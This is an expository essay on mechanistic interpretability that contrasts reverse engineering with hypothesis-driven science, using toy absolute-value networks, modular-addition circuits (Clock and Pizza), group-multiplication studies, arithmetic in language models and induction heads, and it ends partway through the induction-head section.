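# Reverse engineering and hypothesis-driven science as routes to understanding the algorithms inside AI systems

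## Two ways to find out what a trained network does

A neural network is a mathematical function made of a very large number of simple steps. Each step multiplies some incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple rule. One common rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Programmers choose how many steps a network has, how they connect and how the network will learn, but not the weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The language models behind chatbots are networks of this kind with billions of weights, and most use a design called the transformer.

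A network develops its method for doing a task during training. Nobody writes the method down, so anyone who wants to know it has to find it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to do this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

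In reverse engineering, researchers take a trained network apart, describe what the parts compute and check that the description accounts for the network's behaviour. In hypothesis-driven science, they start with a claim that could be false, derive a prediction from it and test the prediction on one network or many. Both approaches aim at algorithmic understanding, which means knowing the steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs well enough to predict what it will do in new cases. The two approaches overlap a good deal, and much of the argument between their supporters arises because they don't specify where the overlap is.

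### Why having the weights is not enough

Trained networks are difficult to understand even with full access to them. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the output for any input and repeat the run exactly. They can also read or change every activation, which is the number (or list of numbers) that a part of the network produces on a given input. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces and can move each atom at will. They argue that researchers understand every individual part of a network but still do not understand the system.

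In a trivial sense, a complete explanation already exists, because writing out every multiplication and addition the network performs on one input formally proves that this input gives this output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and think it a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A reader who worked through its billions of lines would still not know what the network does on the next input. People want an explanation that is much shorter than the full trace and also covers inputs nobody has run.

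Biologists have met a similar problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recall that a map of all the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces behaviour. The analogy is loose because a network's weights also specify how strongly each unit acts on the next, which the wiring map does not. But even with this extra detail, the weights have not been enough to explain how networks produce their behaviour.

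Watching the network from outside also has limits. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers could not have predicted this from ordinary reliability testing, and identifying the label as the part of the image that mattered does not explain why it mattered. They found the explanation inside the model, in units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew about these units, the mistake was easy to predict.

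### Decompose, describe, validate

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypothesis or the decomposition.

Dividing a network into its obvious parts works poorly for reverse engineering. These parts are its units, its layers and, in a transformer, its attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the network stores more features than it has units, an idea called superposition. Attention heads often respond to several unrelated things too. Researchers have tried other ways of dividing networks, but each brings its own assumptions,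 so reverse engineering always starts with some theory of how the network works. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one has already accepted the theory that the network's features are rarely active and lie along directions in the space of activations.

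Researchers can describe a part of a network by finding what makes it active, what its activity causes, or preferably both. The simplest method is to collect the inputs on which the part is most active and look for something they share. This takes little effort, but researchers can easily fool themselves with it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of BERT, an early language model. In that study, people gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The method also tends to produce plausible interpretations of arbitrarily chosen directions, so plausibility alone is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct.

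The third step, validation, tests whether the hypothesis makes good predictions about the network. There are many ways to do this. A researcher can predict what will happen when a part is removed, or use the hypothesis to explain odd failures. A stricter test is to replace part of the network with simple handmade parts, as Cammarata and colleagues did in 2020 for the units that detect curves in an image network. An even stricter test is to use the hypothesis for a practical task and compare it fairly with methods that ignore the network's internals. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability tools have not proved consistently useful in such comparisons, and that researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

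The cases that follow rely mainly on three tools. A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech. Given a language model's activations on "The cat meows for dinner", it should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A sufficiently complicated probe may also have learned the grammar itself rather than found it in the network.

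*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of a network, often by setting its activation to zero, to see what changes. *Activation patching* means copying an activation from one run into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation and inserts it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that this test doesn't show what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Interventions can also push a network into states that never occur in normal use, where it may behave strangely for reasons that have little to do with the question.

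Probing, ablation and patching test different conditions for representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, hold that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make the network misrepresent the property. A successful probe is evidence for only the first condition. Ablation tests the second, since performance should drop when the information is removed. Patching tests the third, since inserting the right activation should make the network treat an input as having a property that it lacks.

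### Two networks, one function

A very small example shows what each kind of evidence can settle. Take two networks that both compute the absolute value of a number x, that is, its size without its sign. The *two-sided* network has two ReLU units and adds their outputs:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The *doubling* network has one ReLU unit, doubles its output and subtracts the input, which reaches the end through a direct connection:

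2 ReLU(x) − x

For x = 3, the two-sided network gives 3 + 0 = 3 and the doubling network gives 6 − 3 = 3. For x = −3, the two-sided network gives 0 + 3 = 3 and the doubling network gives 0 − (−3) = 3. Their outputs also match for every other x, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. Inspecting the weights can distinguish them, because the two-sided network has a unit for negative numbers, while the doubling network has a direct connection with a weight of −1.

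Both networks contain the unit ReLU(x), and its activation is the same in both on every input. A description based on the inputs that activate it ("active for positive numbers, in proportion to their size") would be true of both, and a probe could read from it whether x is positive in either one. Interventions, however, can distinguish the two networks.

| What the researcher does | Output of the two-sided network | Output of the doubling network |
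|---|---|---|
| Nothing, x = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing, x = −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sets ReLU(x) to zero, x = 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Sets ReLU(x) to zero, x = −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Copies ReLU(x) from the run on 3 into the run on −3 | 6 | 9 |

In the two-sided network, the unit handles only positive numbers. In the doubling network, it corrects an output that would otherwise have the wrong sign. The unit has the same causes in both networks but plays a different role in each, so a description of it needs to include both its causes and its role.

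Each network has only three or four weights, so reading them gives a complete understanding of its algorithm. But nobody can tell from these weights which version a new network would learn if it were trained on the same task with both ReLU units and the direct connection available. There are infinitely many candidates, because a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) + c·x equals the absolute value of x whenever a = 1 − c and b = 1 + c. The two-sided network is the case c = 0, and the doubling network is the case c = −1.

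Predicting where training will land on that line requires a claim about training. A simple example is that training tends to produce weights with a small sum of squares. If the weights going into the ReLU units stay fixed, the sum for the remaining three is (1 − c)² + (1 + c)² + c² = 2 + 3c². This is 2 for the two-sided network, 5 for the doubling network and smallest at c = 0. If the claim is true, new networks should cluster around the two-sided version. One could test this by training a hundred networks from different random starting weights. If they landed all over the line, the claim would be false, even if every dissection of an individual network had been correct.

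All hundred networks output the absolute value, so the only way to learn c is to reverse engineer them.

### Two meanings of "science"

People who say that interpretability should be more scientific may be asking for either of two things, which debates tend to conflate. One is to test claims about the mechanism in a particular network by stating what a unit does, predicting what should happen if it is removed, and comparing the prediction with the result. The other is to build a theory of why training produces such mechanisms across many networks. The table above is an example of testing a mechanism, and the argument about small weights is a toy piece of theory about training.

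Reverse engineering and hypothesis-driven science differ in where they start and how far their claims reach. A reverse engineer starts with a particular network and tries to find out what is inside it, so the findings apply first to that network. Someone doing hypothesis-driven science has a claim before examining any network, and often wants it to hold for networks that nobody has trained yet. Reverse engineering also involves hypotheses, because its validation step tests the proposed mechanisms, or should, so it is misleading to contrast it with "science" on that basis.

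Plenty of work falls between these two approaches. In probing, for example, the researcher picks a concept and then looks for it in the network. Sharkey and colleagues therefore classify probing as "concept-based interpretability", which starts with a role and looks for the parts that fill it. They reserve "reverse engineering" for work that starts with a part and tries to find its role. By that standard, a good probing study is hypothesis-driven, though its claim may concern a single network.

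Of the two, theory about training is much less developed. Sharkey and colleagues list several attempts to explain why networks generalise, or do well on inputs they never saw in training. These include theories that training favours simple functions, and singular learning theory, a body of mathematics about models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. In early 2025, they judged that these theories either had not produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers could easily use or had not been connected to interpretability at all. They describe one line of work that tries to make this connection, developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's computations form during training. Learning mechanics, a proposed mathematical theory of how training shapes networks, is a more recent and more ambitious attempt.

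### What makes an understanding "algorithmic"

The word comes from a 1982 scheme by the vision researcher David Marr, which distinguishes three levels at which one can analyse a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

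He and colleagues illustrate this with a cash register. At the computational level, it performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and if it uses decimal, it adds the last digits first and carries when the sum is ten or more. At the implementation level, it may be made of gears or silicon. They would like every interpretability study to state its level, because claims at different levels need different evidence. For example, "this model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim, "it finds the subject, then the subject's number, then the matching verb" is an algorithmic one, and "these neurons encode the subject's number" is about implementation.

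The absolute-value networks agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic one. For large networks, researchers have a more or less complete description of the implementation level and can study the computational level by observing behaviour, but they lack the algorithmic level in between. Davies and Khakzar add that Marr's scheme does not help by itself. Without some interpretation, one can only make the true but useless statement that the activations are the representation and the whole run of the network is the algorithm.

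Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same distinction to judge explanations. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Each formula for the absolute value is behaviourally faithful to both small networks but explanatorily faithful to only one.

They also propose four conditions that an explanation has to meet before it counts as mechanistic interpretability:

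- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself and not the software around it. A language model on its own only gives probabilities for the next piece of text, while the product that people use may add tools, repeated sampling or several models.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really there. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" has causes in the right order, but there is no aether.
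- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "This unit does nothing except handle positive numbers" is falsifiable, and for the doubling network it is false, because setting the unit to zero at x = 3 gives −3 where the claim predicts 0.

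Some testable claims about networks do not meet the causal-mechanistic condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast two explanations of why a metal rod expands when heated. One is that all metals do, by a law of nature. The other is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart. Only the second is causal-mechanistic. "Training prefers small weights" resembles the first. It may be true, it is testable, and it would apply to networks that do not exist yet, but as it stands it does not trace a chain of causes inside a trained network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also class an account by Varma and colleagues of how networks come to generalise as non-ontic, because it rests on a hypothesised measure of how efficient different circuits are.

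This definition places much of the theory about training outside mechanistic interpretability, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi say explicitly that work outside the boundary can be useful. A research programme could meet the definition's four conditions for every network it studied and still be unable to predict what the next training run will produce.

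## Modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights, then explained by theory

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed modulus and keeping the remainder, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and worked out from the weights what method the transformers had learned. Other researchers soon found networks that used a different method, and theorists began to ask why training produces either method.

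### A network that generalised late

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely added two numbers modulo 113. It had a single layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU units. Given the two numbers and an equals sign, it scored each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counted as its answer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step of training.

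The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on unseen ones, as if it had memorised a table. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it *grokking*. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that the transformer design was responsible, until others saw grokking in simpler networks.

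### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as points on a circle, a method they call Fourier multiplication. The network turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. With k = 2, neighbouring numbers are twice as far apart and the sequence goes round twice. The network stores each point as the cosine and sine of its angle, for several frequencies at once.

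Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. It adds up the scores from its frequencies.

The whole procedure is short enough to do by hand for modulus 7, with a = 3 and b = 6. One step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. With k = 1, the number 3 lies at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 lies at 308.6°, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22 and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) ≈ 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is where 2 lies, and 3 + 6 = 9 is indeed 2 modulo 7. The scores are:

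| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than its nearest rivals, 1 and 3, and small errors in the network could erase that lead. On the k = 2 circle, 1 and 3 are farther from 2, so adding its scores widens the lead to 1.60.

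### How the weights gave it away

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that turn each input number into a list of activations. Arbitrary weights would have spread over all 56 distinct frequencies for modulus 113, but only six had any appreciable size. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

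The weights from the 512 units to the 113 scores had the same structure. Nearly everything in them lay along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured the units' activity along each direction and found that the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained over 90% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency also explained more than 85% of the variance in each unit's activity.

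A description can fit this well without capturing what the network uses, so they also tried ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores considerably raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. In a test close to the strict one of swapping in handmade parts, they replaced all 433 well-described units with their formulas. This raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

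### The gradual change behind the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they defined two progress measures to look for it in the network at earlier stages of training. *Restricted loss* is the error when they keep only the five key frequencies in the scores. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training questions when they remove those five. A memorised table is spread over many frequencies, so removing five barely affects it, and excluded loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorisation.

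For the first 1,400 passes, training loss and excluded loss fell together, as expected if the network was memorising answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, performance on unseen questions stayed poor, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already shifting from memorising to the rotation method. Accuracy on unseen questions jumped between 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply. By then the rotation method was in place, and weight decay was removing memorised answers that were now redundant. Without weight decay or some similar form of regularisation, these networks did not grok at all.

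This explains the jump well, but only in hindsight. Both measures require the five key frequencies, which the researchers learned from the fully trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the jump would happen.

Also in 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed a theory that did make predictions. In their theory, a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces its scores with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights with each extra training example, but generalising does not, so the two should be evenly matched at some training set size. A network that has grokked should then return to memorising if its training continues on too few examples ("ungrokking"), and a network trained near the balance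 point should generalise only partly ("semi-grokking"). *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed both predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place this theory outside mechanistic interpretability, yet it predicted two new behaviours that dissecting the network had not predicted.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn this method, which they named the Clock. They used modulus 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it didn't depend on the input. They fixed the attention because the Clock has to multiply something computed from a by something computed from b. Attention can do this, but ReLU units are bad at products, though they handle absolute values easily.

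Both networks placed the numbers on circles, so the embeddings alone would have suggested that they worked in the same way. The one with fixed attention turned out to use another method, the Pizza. It takes the two points on the circle and finds the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the direction of that line gives the answer. But midpoints vary in their distance from the centre, and this changes the scores:

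Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus. In the example with modulus 7 and k = 1, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre. The extra factor is 0.22, which shrinks the lead of the right answer from 0.38 to 0.08. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but its factor is 1, so its lead stays at 0.38. On the k = 2 circle, 3 and 6 are neighbours, and using both frequencies together raises the lead for 3 + 6 to 0.76. The network's confidence in a right answer should therefore depend on the difference between the two inputs if it uses the Pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the Clock.

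Zhong and colleagues tested this by isolating one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also predicted that weakening the attention should push other networks from the Clock to the Pizza. They trained many transformers with attention set at different strengths between fixed and normal, and found a sharp switch between the two algorithms. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they adopted the Clock.

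Many networks used neither method in a clean form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in this experiment had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Among the others, Zhong and colleagues found numbers arranged along lines and three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study. Nanda and colleagues had been right about their network and had checked several variations of it, but their account did not cover all the methods that training can produce on this task.

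### A dispute over group multiplication

The next disagreement was about the same networks on the same task. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things that can be combined in pairs, where every combination can be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, which are combined by doing one reordering after another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks use a general version of the Fourier algorithm to multiply in any group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with every candidate answer. In a network trained on reorderings of five objects, two representations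 explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.

Their larger aim was to test universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits. They found that networks learned representations from the same family, but that which ones they learned, and in what order, varied with the random starting weights. The researchers concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how networks behave in general.

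Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that most units took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks you get when you divide a group using a smaller group inside it. For example, all the reorderings that send object 1 to place 5 form one coset.

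The simplest case uses parity. A reordering is even or odd depending on how many swaps it takes, and combining two reorderings works like adding even and odd numbers. A unit adds a number for the left input (1 if even, −1 if odd) to a number for the right input (−1 if even, 1 if odd). The total is zero exactly when the inputs have the same parity, which makes their combination even. Otherwise the total is 2 or −2, and the ReLU turns −2 into 0. A second unit with the signs reversed can recover that case, just as the two-sided network in the previous section computes an absolute value. Units for other cosets work similarly. For example, one adds numbers that cancel when the combined reordering sends object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five facts of this kind identify any reordering of five objects.

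Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 trained networks. If it is right, reversing the signs of the numbers for one input should stop them from cancelling, but reversing them for both inputs should make no difference. Accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for a second unit. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

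Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and concluded that both sides had described individual units correctly but neither had explained how the units work together. Each unit takes its weights from a small set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves. For one representation of the reorderings of five objects, these vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The circuit has a unit for each ordered pair of points, 25 in all, and their combined output is highest at the right answer. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Their account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the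 same size: the common one needs 25 units, while the rare one needs 100.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues converted them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. Each program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates by how much the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is greater than this possible difference, the real network must be right. When an explanation is incomplete, the possible difference can be so large that the guaranteed accuracy falls to 0%.

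Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five objects. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For roughly half they could guarantee nothing, and inspection showed that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because Wu and colleagues wrote the coset program themselves and accept that some of its assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This weakens the earlier evidence more than the missing guarantees do, because it shows that an explanation can pass those interventions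 and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

### Why training finds waves

None of this work explains why a network would use waves when a lookup table would also give the right answers. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived the waves from a general principle. A network's margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has on any question. With a very weak penalty on the size of the weights, the best solution is the one with the largest margin for a given total weight. Morwani and colleagues worked out this solution for modular addition.

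Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units, in which each unit squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. It assumes that the training data contain every possible question. It shows that every unit in a maximum-margin network uses a single frequency, and that every frequency appears in at least one unit. It also gives the exact value of the largest margin. Networks without this structure can also answer every question correctly, but their margins are smaller.

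The example with modulus 7 shows why using every frequency helps. Suppose the network has a fixed total strength to divide among the three distinct frequencies. Putting it all on k = 1 gives a lead of 0.38. An even split between k = 1 and k = 2 gives half of 1.60, or 0.80. An even split among all three gives 1.17, with the six wrong answers tied. No other split can do better. For each frequency, the scores of the six wrong answers add up to −1, so the average lead over them is always 7/6, or about 1.17, and the smallest lead cannot exceed the average.

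What a fixed total strength means depends on how one measures the weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring unit multiplies its output by eight, and also multiplies its strength by eight in the measure that Morwani and colleagues chose. Under the more common sum of squares, its strength would only quadruple, so a few strong units would produce more output than many weak ones with the same total strength.

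The squaring networks that Morwani and colleagues trained approached the predicted margin and contained all the frequencies. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues dissected used five of its 56 frequencies. This result does not contradict the theorem, because the transformer had ReLU units, attention, a different penalty and only 30% of the data. But anyone who had applied the theorem to it would have correctly predicted the waves and overestimated the number of frequencies. Morwani and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network and found that each unit used mostly, but not exclusively, one frequency.

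A theorem about the best solution also doesn't explain how training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for two-layer networks whose starting weights are very small. At first, every unit has little effect on the output. Each unit changes direction much faster than it grows, so it turns towards whatever best matches the remaining error, and it grows faster as the match improves. When the first unit is large enough to affect the output, the loss drops, the active units adjust to each other, and the remaining error changes. The inactive units then start turning to match the new error. As this repeats, the loss alternates between long flat stretches and sudden drops.

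For modular addition in a network of squaring units, this theory predicts that the network learns frequencies one at a time, starting with the one strongest in the encoding of the inputs. It also predicts the timing and size of each drop in the loss. The reverse engineering had supplied none of this. The general description is still an approximation. Kunin and colleagues prove that it becomes exact for one very simple kind of network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but in other cases they rely on its agreement with experiments.

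The prediction about order does not cover the earlier experiments. Nanda and colleagues encoded each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, which contains every frequency in equal strength, so the rule cannot rank them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the outcome in a two-layer network to the random starting weights, which determine the frequency each unit ends up with. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' observation that the selected frequencies changed from one run to the next. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, for a broader class of modular additions, each unit also lost all but one frequency during training.

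Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the theory from combining two members of a group to combining a sequence of k members. They prove that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn one representation at a time, again in an order that depends on the encoding. They also prove that the number of units these networks need to do the task perfectly grows exponentially with k. Deeper networks avoid this exponential growth. One that processes the sequence step by step needs k steps, and one that combines neighbouring pairs in parallel needs about log k layers. Marchetti and colleagues constructed these deeper solutions themselves, which shows that such solutions exist but not that training will find them.

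### Does a language model add this way?

The circuit reappears in somewhat richer settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) shows a unit, in a model trained on a compositional arithmetic task, that matches Gromov's 2023 formula for modular addition almost perfectly. Language models are a harder case because they learn arithmetic from text along with everything else, and ordinary sums, unlike modular ones, do not wrap round.

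Researchers have described addition in language models in several ways. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models use many heuristics, with many units that each respond to a simple property of the problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and add them by trigonometry much as the Clock does. The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another. They reported parallel pathways, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit.

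Work from 2026 supports parts of each. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sorts units in three Llama 3 models by whether they respond to a range of values, a remainder, a pattern or an exact value, in the inputs or in the result. The units mostly kept the same type of heuristic whether the problem appeared in symbols, words or code, though less so for division. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and found 28 units in layer 18 that take part in both plain addition and sums about hours, weekdays and months. These units group by frequency, as in the small networks.

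For months, Llama reuses the circles it has for decimal numbers, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, according to the summary in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). A direct analogy with the small networks would instead suggest a circle with a period of 12. Each of Llama's circles is ambiguous by itself, but together they identify the sum. The circle with period 10, for example, gives only the last digit.

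Feucht and colleagues also intervened on the 28 units, which make up 0.2% of their layer. On one prompt about the time of day, the unmodified model was right 86% of the time. With all the other units in that layer set to zero, it was still right 79% of the time. With only the 28 set to zero, accuracy fell to 48%, and with their signs reversed it fell to 17%. So the model relies heavily on the 28 units for this prompt, but other parts of it contribute too. The result was less clear on a prompt about the time of a flight, which the unmodified model got right 39% of the time. Accuracy fell to 20% when only the 28 units were kept in that layer, and to 23% when they were set to zero.

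These interventions do not settle which description is right, because removing useful units hurts performance under all of them. Listing what each unit responds to does not settle it either, because the same unit can fit more than one description. A unit that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic about remainders, but it also repeats with a period of 10, so it could belong to a circle. Similarly, pathways for rough size and the last digit look much like circles with long and short periods. The main difference between the descriptions is whether the model applies one rule to all pairs of numbers or combines many separate facts about particular cases.

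Editing a model's activations to represent numbers halfway between integers could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that while a model is adding 23 and 45, a researcher moves 23 half a step towards 24 on every circle and along the line for size, and moves 45 half a step towards 46 in the same way. If the model adds angles, the half steps add up to one, and it should answer 69 about as confidently as it would normally answer 68. If it relies on units that respond to particular digits and patterns, a number between 23 and 24 matches none of them properly, and the errors should vary from pair to pair. If it has one pathway for size and another that looks up last digits, its answers should be roughly the right size but have unreliable last digits.

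The experiment would need a control, in case the edit disrupts the model. Moving 23 a full step to 24 and leaving 45 unchanged should give 69 on any of these accounts. If it does not, the edit has missed some of what the model uses to represent the number, and the half-step result cannot be interpreted.

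## Induction heads: from a circuit in a small model to a claim about all language models

The small networks in the previous section learned only the task they were trained on. Researchers discovered induction heads in a language model and soon claimed that these heads account for most of what language models of any size learn from the text in their context.

### How the circuit works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An induction head helps the model predict text that repeats. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, the head raises the score of "Dursley" when "Mrs" comes up again. In general, it raises the score of B after the sequence A B … A.

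The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position in the text. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and brings over the values from the positions that match best. The two heads communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

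Take the sequence A B C A. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches a search for "preceded by A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | no |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | no |

The *induction head*, in a later layer, forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head added, so the best match is position 2. It copies the token there, B, and raises B's score as the next token. A head that compared tokens directly would match position 1 and copy A instead.

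### Finding it in the weights

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers. Ordinary transformers also have layers of units, called MLP layers, between the attention layers. Without MLP layers, one can rewrite the model as a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores and interpret each path separately. They found that one-layer models hold large tables of associations, such as which token tends to follow B if A appeared earlier.

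In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can also use the output of a head in the first layer. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of heads was connected in this way. Most pairs had little connection, but several second-layer heads made their keys from the output of a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, these second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token.

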